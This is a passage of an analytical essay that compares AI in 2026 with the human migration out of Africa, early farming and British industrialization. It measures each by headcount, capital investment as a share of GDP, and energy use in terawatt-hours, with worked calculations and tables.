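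The newest estimate is much higher because it is a projection. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates how many AI chips could be made with shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, from 2025 to 2027. It then multiplies that total by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Running day and night, agents built on the best models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of eight billion employees, more than twice the world's workforce.

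These hours are capacity that companies may not use. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the industry's present growth would take its revenue to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Chips also fall short of their specifications. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but in its test of Nvidia's GB300 chip on one model, Kimi K3, the chip did about half the work predicted, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

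The agents' working hours also look more modest in actual use. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents never stopped, they would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents working alongside staff spend about 80% of each session waiting for a human to reply. If all 30,000 idled that much, they would work the hours of about 25,000 people, or roughly five full-time workers for each employee. That is close to Anthropic's measurement for August, when the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every human hour, though Diario TI points out that six times the hours does not mean six times the value. Anthropic assumed that people work 40 hours a week and counted the agents' total running time, leaving out waits of more than half an hour.

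Whether an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's depends on the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the kind of work Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models scored 65% on average. When Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a retest of newer models in November, none had met the group's standard for an employee.

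There is a good case for counting these systems anyway. Much of the work they do at Anthropic is work its engineers did by hand two years ago, and people hired to do it would be included in the headcount. Leaving the systems out makes AI's workforce look smaller as AI takes over more of the work.

But the agents run on chips, which already count as physical capital, and the power those chips draw already counts as energy. Adding the agents to the workforce as well would count the same input twice. The choice of category also affects any later calculation. Douglas and Verstyuk model progress in AI as depending on computing power and researchers together, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which they took from the share of research organisations' output that goes on pay. In their formula, ten times as much computing power raises output about 1.6-fold, and ten times as many researchers raises it about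 6.3-fold. Agents would therefore add far more to the result if they were counted as researchers rather than as computing power.

If AI systems count as workers, steam engines must too. British steam engines had a combined power of about 35,000 horsepower in 1800, and one horsepower is about what ten labourers can sustain, so the engines did the work of about 350,000 men. Counting them would increase Britain's industrial workforce by a quarter. Counting digital workers would multiply AI's workforce many times over if the central estimate of 40 million is anywhere near right. Counting both therefore supports the commenter's claim, but the range on that estimate is so wide that the claim shouldn't depend on it. The table therefore gives digital workers their own row.

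### The headcounts side by side

| | Modern humans | Farming | British industry, about 1800 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originators | Same as the early core | Unknown | 1,000 to 10,000 | 11,000 to 150,000 |
| Early core | 3,000 to 30,000 leaving Africa; 60,000 to 200,000 at the origin | 100,000 to 1 million, about half of them workers | 140,000 in cotton mills and coal mines; 1.4 million in all industry | 700,000 to 3.6 million; 8 million with software developers |
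| Core's share of the world | Perhaps 1% to 10% for those leaving Africa | 2% to 20% | 0.03% to 0.3% of workers | 0.02% to 0.1% of workers; 0.2% with software developers |
| Machines as workers | None | None | 350,000 | 2 million to 1.7 billion |
| Reach | Everyone | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Unknown |

The low figure for AI's originators includes only the technical staff of the five laboratories, while the high figure adds their other employees, researchers elsewhere and about 30,000 chip designers. AI has more originators than British industry had, probably about ten times as many. As a share of world population the two are about equal, at somewhere between one and twenty people per million, because the world now has eight times as many people as in 1800.

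For the early core, the commenter is right about absolute numbers. AI's workforce is larger than the whole founding population of modern humans. Even on the low count, it is also larger than the commenter's number of early farmers, once children and others who didn't work are left out. It is in the same range as the workforce of British industry around 1800. But comparing shares supports Hanson. Early farmers' share of their world was at least twenty times AI workers' share of the global workforce of about 3.6 billion, and only the comparison with British industry is close.

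By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users, more than the world's population when Watt patented his steam engine. That doesn't settle whether AI rivals past transitions, because people can use a chatbot, for example to find a recipe, without changing how they live or work.

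## Capital

On figures from IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026), the AI boom is nearly sixty times as big as the American railway boom of the late nineteenth century in today's dollars, but less than twice as big as a share of GDP. The railways cost about $173 billion in today's dollars, and data centres are set to cost $10 trillion. As a share of GDP, spending was a little over 2% a year for railways and is nearly 4% for AI.

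Both comparisons use the same spending. Around 1880, the American economy produced roughly $11 billion a year, so its railways cost about $250 million a year, or $5 billion over two decades. Consumer prices have risen about 33-fold since then, which makes that $5 billion close to IPM's $173 billion. Even after adjusting for inflation, the economy is about ninety times larger than it was, because there are nearly seven times as many Americans and each of them produces far more. Dividing by GDP removes this growth as well as the change in prices, and economists usually prefer it because it measures how much of its output a country puts into one thing.

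AI spending can exceed that of a past transition in dollars but fall short of it as a share of GDP. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* compares AI spending of $500 billion, or 1.6% of GDP, with the peak of railway building, which took $18 billion in today's money, or 6% of GDP. AI spending was 28 times larger in dollars and about a quarter as large as a share of GDP.

Shares have drawbacks too. They don't show how much a country can spare. About half of American workers farmed in 1880, and most families spent nearly everything they earned on food, clothes and rent, so 2% of output was a bigger sacrifice then than it would be now. And if AI made the economy grow much faster, AI would look smaller by this measure because its share of GDP would shrink.

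A share also doesn't show what a country gives up. IPM reports that since 2024 the yearly value of new data-centre construction has risen by $48 billion, to $85 billion, while the yearly value of new house and apartment construction has fallen by $29 billion. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because high interest rates also discourage home building.

### From one gigawatt to $10.3 trillion

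IPM's figures, like most recent claims that AI exceeds the railways, come from a finance professor at Columbia Business School. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper he wrote for a Brookings Institution conference in September, started from the cost of a single large site and worked up to the whole country:

1. The site draws 200 megawatts of electricity. (A megawatt is a million watts, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt.) Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of it, which leaves about 167 megawatts for the computers.
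2. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the site can run about 1,170 cabinets. At $4 million each, they cost $4.7 billion, and other computing equipment brings the total to $5.6 billion.
3. The building costs $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The whole site therefore costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.
4. He expects American companies to finish 183 gigawatts between 2025 and 2032, more than three times what the country has now. At $41 billion each, those gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion.
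5. The cost per gigawatt also rises by about 4% a year, and by 2032 companies will have paid for part of another 118 gigawatts that they finish later. With both included, the total is $10.3 trillion.

If the new sites open at an even pace, rising costs account for about $1.1 trillion of the last step and unfinished sites for about $1.7 trillion. He assumes that companies will never finish another 227 gigawatts, more than 40% of the capacity in his model.

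$10.3 trillion over eight years is about $1.3 trillion a year, which he puts at 3.63% of American GDP. That percentage doesn't depend much on how fast the economy grows. In *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, 许 gives a share of 3.5% with 2% real growth and 3% inflation, and about 3% if AI raised real growth to 4%.

Van Nieuwerburgh had already made the comparison in a March draft, using a simpler method. He assumed that companies would build 200 gigawatts in full and multiplied that by the same cost. The table shows both sets of results as average investment per year.

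| Boom in the United States | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.66% of GDP |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.13% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| AI | 2.8% (2025–2032) | 3.63% (2025–2032) |

The paper's estimates for past transitions changed almost as much as its estimate for AI. In six months, the figure for electrification fell by half and the figure for telecoms rose by more than a third, although the history behind them had not changed. After another revision in October, the estimate for AI was about $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP a year, according to The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*. AI exceeds the railways in every version, by anywhere from about a sixth to more than 60%.

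In an interview with Brookings, he said that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The AI figure does include chips, which are roughly the data-centre equivalent of trains. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI site, and without it AI would average 1.2% of GDP, about half the railways' share. A fair comparison would instead add trains to the railway figure, which could matter more than any of these revisions because it would narrow AI's lead and might remove it.

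Six of the eight years in Van Nieuwerburgh's projection are still to come, which matters most for the commenter's claim that AI development "already" rivals past transitions. The projection is easy to misread. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Economy* described AI as "already year over year the biggest infrastructure build in American history", based on a chart that showed an average up to 2032. Whether companies will spend that much depends partly on whether AI can earn the trillions of dollars a year needed to repay the investment.

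### What companies have already spent

The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI investment was 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The bank Goldman Sachs estimates 1.8% for the whole year, or $581 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Investment Eyed At $1 Trillion In 2026* (2026). Both figures exceed the September averages for canals and electrification. Only Goldman's exceeds those for highways and telecoms, and neither reaches the railways' 2.24%.

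Timing explains part of the gap between 0.8% and 1.8%. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Van Nieuwerburgh expects their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, to double from just over $400 billion in 2025 to more than $800 billion in 2026. When spending doubles in a year, first-quarter spending is about 25% below that year's average, so Epoch AI's 0.8% would become slightly more than 1% for the whole of 2026.

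The rest comes from different definitions of AI and different records. The broadest count includes all computing. AI Data Analytics Network's *Data center investment drives US economy growth* reports that Harvard economist Jason Furman found investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025. But that includes office laptops and payroll software, most of which companies would have bought without an AI boom.

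To separate AI from other investment, Epoch AI takes official statistics on computer spending as a share of GDP, extends the 2015 to 2022 trend, and counts only what companies spent above it as AI. It then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment, which it calculates from Nvidia's sales and from the sales and market share of one supplier, Arista.

Official statistics were not designed to measure AI investment. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) explain in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the national accounts have no line for AI. Construction figures cover only the buildings, which are the smaller part of a data centre's value, and computer figures include ordinary office machines. An old trend also becomes a less reliable guide to what companies would have spent without AI the further it is extended.

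Goldman instead starts from company accounts. Analysts expect the American hyperscalers to spend $794 billion in 2026, but some of that will go to data centres abroad and some to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Goldman subtracts each company's 2022 spending, assuming that nearly all the increase since then is for AI, and uses the announced locations of projects to estimate how much goes abroad. It then adds spending by private and foreign companies. The resulting estimate of AI investment in the United States is about $200 billion below the $794 billion figure, while the global estimate is about $200 billion above it, at $1.019 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026).

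Company accounts also miss some spending. Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, its two-gigawatt data-centre project that costs about $30 billion, to investors and will rent it from the joint venture. Soto and colleagues warn that as hyperscalers lease more of their buildings, their reported capital expenditure will increasingly understate what they use. Including leases can count the same building twice, in the accounts of both owner and tenant, and Goldman leaves them out where it can.

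Imports cause another difference. If the bakery buys a $10,000 oven from Italy, American investment and imports both rise by $10,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP doesn't change. Much of the equipment in American data centres comes from Asia, so AI can be a large share of investment while adding little to growth. Goldman expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2027, but only 0.2 points if semiconductors are left out, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Goldman also thinks the official investment figures miss some semiconductor spending, which would make any estimate based on them too low.

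Imported servers are as much a part of the capital devoted to AI as domestic ones, so Goldman's 1.8% is the better figure for the commenter's claim. It may be somewhat high, since not everything that cloud companies have added since 2022 is for AI, while Epoch AI's 0.8% is probably low.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Kantrowitz in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?* that the share is "actually much higher" already than Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6%. In 2026, 3.6% of American GDP is about $1.16 trillion, more than Goldman's total for the whole world, so Patel would have to be counting much that Goldman leaves out. Goldman's November forecast, reported by CNA, uses a wider definition that covers AI-related hardware and intellectual property. On that basis, Goldman expects spending to reach a yearly rate of more than $900 billion by the end of 2026, or about 2.8%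 of GDP, and nearly 4% a year later. On the widest definition, then, AI spending is passing the railways' average about now.

### Peaks and averages

Comparing one year of AI spending with a twenty-year average for railways favours AI, because the average includes the quiet years. Tunguz's 6% figure for a peak in railway spending is more than two and a half times Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 1870 to 1890. Tunguz calculates that AI spending would have to reach $2.1 trillion a year by 2030 to match that peak.

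The result also depends on the length of the period. Railway investment averaged about 2.5% of American GDP in the 1830s and 1840s and 2.9% in the 1850s, but 4.3% in the seven years from 1848 to 1854, according to a working paper that tripletao quoted on a programmers' forum. That seven-year average is higher than Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63% for AI over a similar period of eight years.

Goldman found that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies usually peaked at between 2% and 5% of GDP. AI investment, at 1.8% of GDP in 2026, is just under that range, and Goldman's August forecast of 2.8% for 2028 is inside it. AI investment is therefore about as large as in earlier booms, but it is too early to call it the largest because no one can yet know its peak.

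### Chips that wear out

Railways last longer than computer chips. Companies could still profitably use track from the 1880s in the 1920s, and locomotives and rolling stock lasted 20 to 40 years, according to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* (Kshirsagar, 2025). Investors in earlier booms often lost their money, but the public still had the railways. Kshirsagar doubts that AI will leave as much behind, because chips have short lives and better software may reduce the need for them.

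Large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five or six years. A chip may still work after that, but a newer one does so much more with the same electricity that the old one may not be worth running.

How long assets last has a large effect on how much capital a boom leaves behind. This comparison assumes that computing equipment lasts five years, data-centre buildings and power lines 25, and railways 40, that each loses value evenly, and that GDP stays constant. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, AI investment would then total 29% of a year's GDP over eight years and leave capital worth 14%, while railway investment would total 45% over twenty years and leave 34%. The railways would therefore leave more than twice as much capital, even though AI investment took a larger share of GDP each year.

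Depreciation matters much less for AI's current capital stock, because most of the equipment is too new to have lost much value. Goldman estimates worldwide AI investment from 2022 to the end of 2026 at $1.8 trillion, more than half of it in 2026 alone. Early industrial machines also had short working lives, since cotton manufacturers kept replacing their spinning machines with better ones.

A dollar buys far more computing power in 2026 than it did in 2022, so spending measured in dollars understates how fast computing capacity has grown. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures, and adds that building costs have risen, so dollar spending overstates the growth in construction.

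### America and the world

Most of these shares describe the United States, where AI investment is concentrated. Goldman puts the US share of that investment at 57%, and The Indian Express cites estimates of about three-quarters, while the country produces about a quarter of the world's output. AI investment is therefore a much smaller share of world output than of US output. In late 2025 the International Energy Agency put that year's worldwide investment in data centres at $580 billion, or roughly 0.5% of world output of about $117 trillion. That figure includes data centres that mainly store email or stream films. Goldman's estimate for 2026, which covers only AI, is 0.9%.

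The railways' share also shrinks when measured against world output, so AI doesn't necessarily fall short of them. The United States produced about a tenth of the world's output between 1870 and 1890, so Van Nieuwerburgh's 2.24% of American GDP was about 0.25% of world output. American companies laid slightly more than two-fifths of the world's new track in those years, so if track cost the same everywhere, railways worldwide took nearly 0.6% of world output. European lines usually cost more per mile, so the true figure was probably higher. AI's share was close to that in 2025 and is probably above it in 2026. The commenter is therefore right that AI already rivals the railways on the world measure, though narrowly.

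Within the United States, the spending is concentrated in a few states. IPM reports projections of $638 billion of data-centre spending in Texas and $249 billion in Virginia over three years. That averages about 7% of Texas's output and 10% of Virginia's each year, higher than any national average in Van Nieuwerburgh's table, although much of the money would go to chip makers elsewhere.

Hanson's argument was about single ventures, and even the most ambitious of these is small relative to world output. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion in the coming years, according to The Indian Express's account of the prospectus. Even if it spent all of that in one year, the total would be about 0.4% of world output.

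### Britain's investment

Van Nieuwerburgh's booms help in judging the size of AI investment, but none of them was the start of any of the three transitions. The American railway boom of 1870 to 1890 came a century after Watt's patent. Testing the commenter's claim requires a comparison with Britain in the late eighteenth century, when there was no railway boom.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that Britain invested 5.7% of its national income in 1760, 7.9% in 1801 and 11.7% in 1831. These figures cover all long-lasting assets, including houses, ships, canals and farm buildings. Between 1760 and 1801, as the steam and cotton industries were getting started, the rate rose by only about two percentage points. AI investment has grown from very little to 1.8% of American GDP in about four years. The two increases are not quite comparable, because Britain's is the rise in total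 investment, while some of the AI money may have come out of other American investment, such as housing.

Britain's total investment in 1801 was worth about $2 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars, so AI investment in 2026 is about 500 times larger. AI's share of world output is also larger. Britain produced perhaps 4% of the world's output around 1800, so the rise in its investment rate was equal to a little under 0.1% of world output, compared with 0.9% for AI.

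Britain had an investment boom in the 1840s, when thousands of people bought shares in new railway companies. Spending on railways reached about 7% of Britain's GDP in 1847, nearly four times AI's share of American GDP in 2026, and fell to around 2% by 1850. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of line between 1844 and 1847, but the companies never built about a third of it. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to abandon a similar share of planned data centres. If AI is only beginning, however, the railway boom is a poor match for AI in 2026, because Britain had already been using steam engines for 135 years by 1847.

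### Capital before money

The first modern humans had little capital because they moved camp often and could own only what they could carry. They had stone tools, spears and clothes, and could replace most of them in days.

Farmers had far more capital. A herd is capital, like the baker's oven, because breeding animals produce young year after year. Houses are capital too, and by about 8000 BC the people of Jericho had also built a stone tower that archaeologists estimate took 11,000 days of work. Stored grain is harder to classify. The rule that excluded the baker's flour would exclude grain too, because people eat it, but a farming village needed seed for the next year and a reserve against a bad harvest to survive. Historians usually count such stocks as working capital. People near the Dead Sea built granaries about 9300 BC, before they had fully domesticated crops.

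No one can price these things, but we can guess how long people worked to produce them. A family of five eats about a tonne of grain a year, and its store, full after the harvest and nearly empty before the next one, holds about half a year's food on average. A mud-brick house might take a few months to build and last for decades, and a small herd might be worth another few months' work. Together, the grain, house and herd are worth about a year of the family's output, or half a year without the grain. The commenter's early farmers were 2% to 20% of the world's people, so if they produced about as much per person as everybody else, their capital was worth between 1% and 20% of the world's yearly output. At subsistence incomes, that is between $50 million and $2 billion in today's money.

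The nearest equivalent for British industry is a 1788 count by Patrick Colquhoun, a Glasgow merchant. He valued all the country's cotton mills and spinning machines at about £1 million, less than 1% of Britain's national income.

| | Early farmers | British cotton, 1788 | AI, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital counted | Herds, houses, grain stores | Mills and spinning machines | Data centres, chips, power equipment |
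| Value in today's money | $0.05 to 2 billion | About $0.2 billion | $1.8 trillion, before wear |
| Compared with one year's world output | 1% to 20% | About 0.03% | About 1.6% |

In absolute terms, AI's capital is at least several hundred times larger than that of early farming or early industry. By share, it probably falls short of early farming, although the ranges overlap at the low end. AI's share is about fifty times that of British cotton, which was only part of early industry. If the mines, ironworks and canals had ten times as much capital as the cotton mills, AI's share would still be about five times their combined share.

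AI's share of the world's capital spending is also much larger than its share of the world's workers. It employs at most about 0.2% of workers, but spending on it equals nearly 1% of world output.

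## Energy

Joules can measure both a forager's food and a data centre's electricity, so some researchers also convert people, machines and land into energy. But forms of energy differ greatly in quality. The chips that make up most of AI's capital run on electricity, while the earlier transitions ran on food, firewood and coal. Depending on which form one counts, AI can look two or three times larger or smaller relative to them.

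### Fuel, electricity and useful work

Burning a kilogram of good coal releases about eight kilowatt-hours of heat, roughly the energy a refrigerator uses in a week. A typical power station turns about 40% of that heat into electricity and loses the rest through its chimneys and cooling water, so the kilogram yields a little over three kilowatt-hours of electricity. An electric motor converts more than 90% of that electricity into useful work, such as lifting, spinning or pumping.

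Newcomen's engines turned heat directly into work, but got only about 0.05 kilowatt-hours from a kilogram of coal, less than 1% of its heat. Watt's engines converted perhaps 2% to 4%. People are more efficient than either. A labourer who works at a tenth of a horsepower for eight hours does about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work, a fifth of the energy in an average person's daily food.

A computer chip turns all its electricity into heat, so it does no useful work in this sense. Its product is calculation, which has no equivalent in joules. One can therefore compare the fuel used by AI and by the earlier transitions, or compare AI's electricity with the work of steam engines, since both could drive a machine. Many popular comparisons instead compare AI's electricity with the heat of burning coal, which understates AI's relative energy use.

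Power is the rate at which energy is used. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy.

### What AI uses

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before and slightly more than 1.5% of world demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives world consumption as 28,600 terawatt-hours, which makes the share 1.7%. The lower percentage is probably a share of a larger total that includes electricity lost in the wires.

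Only part of this electricity runs AI. Spencer and Singh count separately the sites that have large numbers of specialised AI chips, and expect their consumption to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 terawatt-hours. That implies a little under 155 in 2025, a figure that the report's text doesn't give. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides from the same agency, allows a check. Kauf shows AI sites tripling between 2025 and 2030 while conventional ones grow by 40%. If AI sites used *a* terawatt-hours in 2025 and conventional ones *c*, and the 2030 total is 945, then

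$$a + c = 485, \qquad 3a + 1.4c = 945$$

which gives 166 for AI. Starting instead from the 465 terawatt-hours for AI in 2030 leaves 480 for conventional sites, which means 343 for them in 2025 and 142 for AI. About 150 is a reasonable middle figure.

This count misses AI that runs on ordinary servers and phones, and it includes some specialised chips that do other jobs, such as scientific simulation. Because companies publish little about their own energy use, the agency's model multiplies server shipments by estimates of how much power each server draws. The model leaves out the networks that connect data centres to their customers, and the count also excludes the energy used to make the chips.

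AI sites used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the same growth in 2026 would bring them to about 225 terawatt-hours. Reaching 465 terawatt-hours in 2030 would require growth of only 25% a year, which would put 2026 at about 190. A fair guess for 2026 is 200.

The largest sites are growing faster still. The agency tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres by satellite, and their potential capacity reached 17 gigawatts in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). They should have about 50 gigawatts once complete. The world's data centres have 120 gigawatts in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

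A site's capacity is the most power it could draw. On average, data centres draw 48% of capacity, by Spencer and Singh's figures, because chips sit idle part of the time and operators install spare equipment. At that rate, the 93 largest sites, with a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts, would use about 71 terawatt-hours in a year, compared with 149 at full power. All AI-focused sites together used 150 terawatt-hours in 2025, so their average draw was, by coincidence, the same as the capacity of the 93 largest.

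Answering written questions takes very little of this electricity. Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI gave 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 terawatt-hours a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use. They conclude that most of the planned capacity must be for training, images, video and agents, though no company has published the split. An agent that reasons through a task can use about 50 watt-hours in its chips alone, some 150 times as much as a ChatGPT query, so the number of chatbot users, about a billion, is a poor guide to AI's energy use.

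Running finished models now takes more energy than training them, according to Spencer and Singh, so these totals would fall by more than half if they covered only AI development.

### Food and firewood

*A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) puts the average person's food at 2,500 kilocalories, or 2.9 kilowatt-hours, a day. That is 1,060 kilowatt-hours a year. At that rate, the 3,000 to 30,000 people who left Africa ate 0.003 to 0.03 terawatt-hours' worth of food a year.

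The migrants and early farmers also used fire. In 1971 the geologist Earl Cook estimated that a hunter with fire used about 5,000 kilocalories (5.8 kilowatt-hours) a day in food and wood, and that a farmer in the Fertile Crescent around 5000 BC used about 12,000 (14 kilowatt-hours), including the work of animals. At those rates, the migrants used 0.006 to 0.06 terawatt-hours a year, and the 100,000 to one million early farmers used 0.5 to 5. The farmers' figure is probably too high for the first planters, who had no oxen.

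AI's 150 terawatt-hours would equal the food energy of about 140 million people, or 30 times the highest estimate for the farmers' total energy supply. The commenter is right about absolute amounts for these two transitions, and no plausible error in the headcounts could change that.

### Steam engines and data centres

Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) gives the power of the steam engines in British industry, based largely on John Kanefsky's survey of the surviving records. One horsepower is 0.746 kilowatts. The 35,000 horsepower of 1800 therefore comes to

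$$35{,}000 \times 0.746 = 26{,}110 \text{ kilowatts} \approx 26 \text{ megawatts}$$

and 17 gigawatts is about 650 times as much.

| Year | British steam power, horsepower | Megawatts | 17 gigawatts as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 4 | 4,600 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 26 | 650 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 1,540 | 11 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 7,200 | 2.4 |

The 93 AI sites have more than twice the power capacity of all the steam engines in British industry in 1907, well over a century after Britain began to industrialize. The average site, at about 180 megawatts, has seven times the combined power of all British steam engines in 1800. The steam figures exclude locomotives and ships.

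In 1800, however, British industry still got most of its power from water wheels, which supplied about 120,000 horsepower. Windmills supplied another 15,000. Adding both to steam brings the total to 170,000 horsepower, or 127 megawatts, and cuts AI's multiple from 650 to about 130.

The comparison also exaggerates AI's scale because it sets the electricity that data centres use against the mechanical work that steam engines produced. The gap is much smaller when measured by fuel. If the engines of 1800 turned 2% of their coal's heat into work on average, they needed about 1,300 megawatts of heat to deliver 26 megawatts. Power stations that are 40% efficient need 42,500 megawatts of heat to supply 17 gigawatts, about 33 times as much as the engines needed. Most of the difference between this ratio and the 650-fold gap in power comes from the heat that early steam engines wasted.

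### Coal and electricity

Coal output is a broader measure of industrial Britain. The economic historian Michael Flinn estimated that British mines produced about 5.2 million tons in 1750, 15 million in 1800, 22 million in 1815 and 30 million in 1830. Output was about 60 million tons in 1850, and the first official count, in 1854, was nearly 65 million.

The conversion to terawatt-hours uses the energy industry's standard figure of 29.3 gigajoules per tonne of coal. A megawatt-hour is 3.6 gigajoules. British coal contained somewhat less energy on average, so the results are a little high.

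1. Dividing 29.3 by 3.6 gives 8.14 megawatt-hours of heat per tonne, or 8.14 terawatt-hours per million tonnes.
2. British coal therefore supplied about 42 terawatt-hours of heat in 1750, 122 in 1800 and 490 in 1850.
3. AI's 150 terawatt-hours, divided by 8.14, equals 18.4 million tonnes. Output rose from 15 million tons in 1800 to 22 million in 1815, and at a steady rate of growth it passed 18.4 million in about 1808.
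4. To generate 150 terawatt-hours, power stations with an efficiency of 40% would burn fuel containing 375. That equals 46 million tonnes, which Britain reached in the early 1840s.

| Electricity | Terawatt-hours | Coal with the same heat | Britain mined that much in | Coal to generate it | Britain mined that much in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sites, 2025 | 150 | 18 million tonnes | about 1808 | 46 million tonnes | early 1840s |
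| AI sites, 2026 (estimate) | 200 | 25 million tonnes | about 1820 | 61 million tonnes | about 1850 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 60 million tonnes | about 1850 | 149 million tonnes | about 1880 |

Including power-station losses moves the date by about thirty years. The figure for AI lies between the two columns, because not all of its electricity comes from fuel. Tom's Hardware reports that coal and gas supply about 60% of data centres' power. Counting losses only on that part gives 285 terawatt-hours for 2025, equivalent to 35 million tonnes of coal, which is what Britain mined in a year in the mid-1830s. Statisticians disagree about how to count wind and solar power, which use no fuel, so the comparisons below use the full 375 terawatt-hours. That is the fuel AI's electricity would need if all of it came from power stations with these losses.

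Total British coal use overstates the energy used by early industry, since households burned perhaps half of the coal in 1800. The historian Paul Warde estimates that coal already supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales around 1700, before Newcomen built his engine. Coal also greatly reduced Britain's need for woodland, but before 1800 people used it mostly to keep warm.

Steam engines used little of the coal mined in Britain in 1800. If they ran twelve hours a day, six days a week (about 3,750 hours a year), their 26 megawatts of capacity delivered about 0.1 terawatt-hours of work. At 2% efficiency, this took 5 terawatt-hours of coal, or 600,000 tonnes, about 4% of what the mines produced. This coal is the closest British equivalent to the electricity AI data centres use, since both powered the new machines. On that basis, AI used 75 times as much fuel in 2025 as British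 steam engines did in 1800.

### Shares of the world's energy

The world used 655 exajoules (about 182,000 terawatt-hours) of energy in 2025, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide*. AI's 375 terawatt-hours are 0.2% of that.

Vaclav Smil estimates that the world used about 5,650 terawatt-hours of energy in 1800, nearly all of it from wood, straw and dung, and about 7,800 in 1850. By these estimates, British coal supplied about 2% of the world's energy in 1800 and 6% in 1850.

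The first farmers accounted for a much larger share of human energy use, between 5% and 40% including food. They were between 2% and 20% of the world's people, and each used about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with a forager's 5.8. The migrants from Africa used about as much energy per head as everyone else, so their share of energy was the same as their share of people.

| | Fuel or food, terawatt-hours a year | Share of the world's energy at the time |
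|---|---|---|
| People leaving Africa | 0.006 to 0.06 | 1% to 10% |
| Early farmers | 0.5 to 5 | 5% to 40% |
| British steam engines, 1800 | 5 | 0.1% |
| All British coal, 1800 | 122 | 2% |
| AI sites, 2025 | 375 | 0.2% |

AI uses more energy in absolute terms than any of the past transitions compared here, and three times as much as all British coal supplied in 1800. As a share of total human energy use at the time, it ranks below all of them except steam engines. Early farming ranks near the bottom in absolute terms but at the top by share. The people who left Africa used less energy than a single large data centre, but they accounted for a much larger share of human energy use than AI does today.

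Whether AI's share of world energy use matches that of steam depends on the year chosen for steam. In 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's first engine, British industry had 165,000 horsepower of steam, and its engines had improved. At an efficiency of 3.5%, they would have burned about 13 terawatt-hours of coal, or 0.2% of the world's energy. AI's share in 2025 was about the same.

AI uses a larger share of the world's electricity, 0.5%, than of its total energy, because most energy is not used to generate electricity. Its share of electricity is higher still in the United States, which accounted for 46% of the world's data-centre consumption in 2025. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030. Even so, AI is far less central to energy use than coal was in Britain, where it supplied roughly four-fifths of all energy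 in 1800.

The energy data clearly support Hanson on single ventures. The data centres of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 terawatt-hours in 2024. Including power-station losses, that is about 0.15% of the world's energy, and most of it went to work other than AI.

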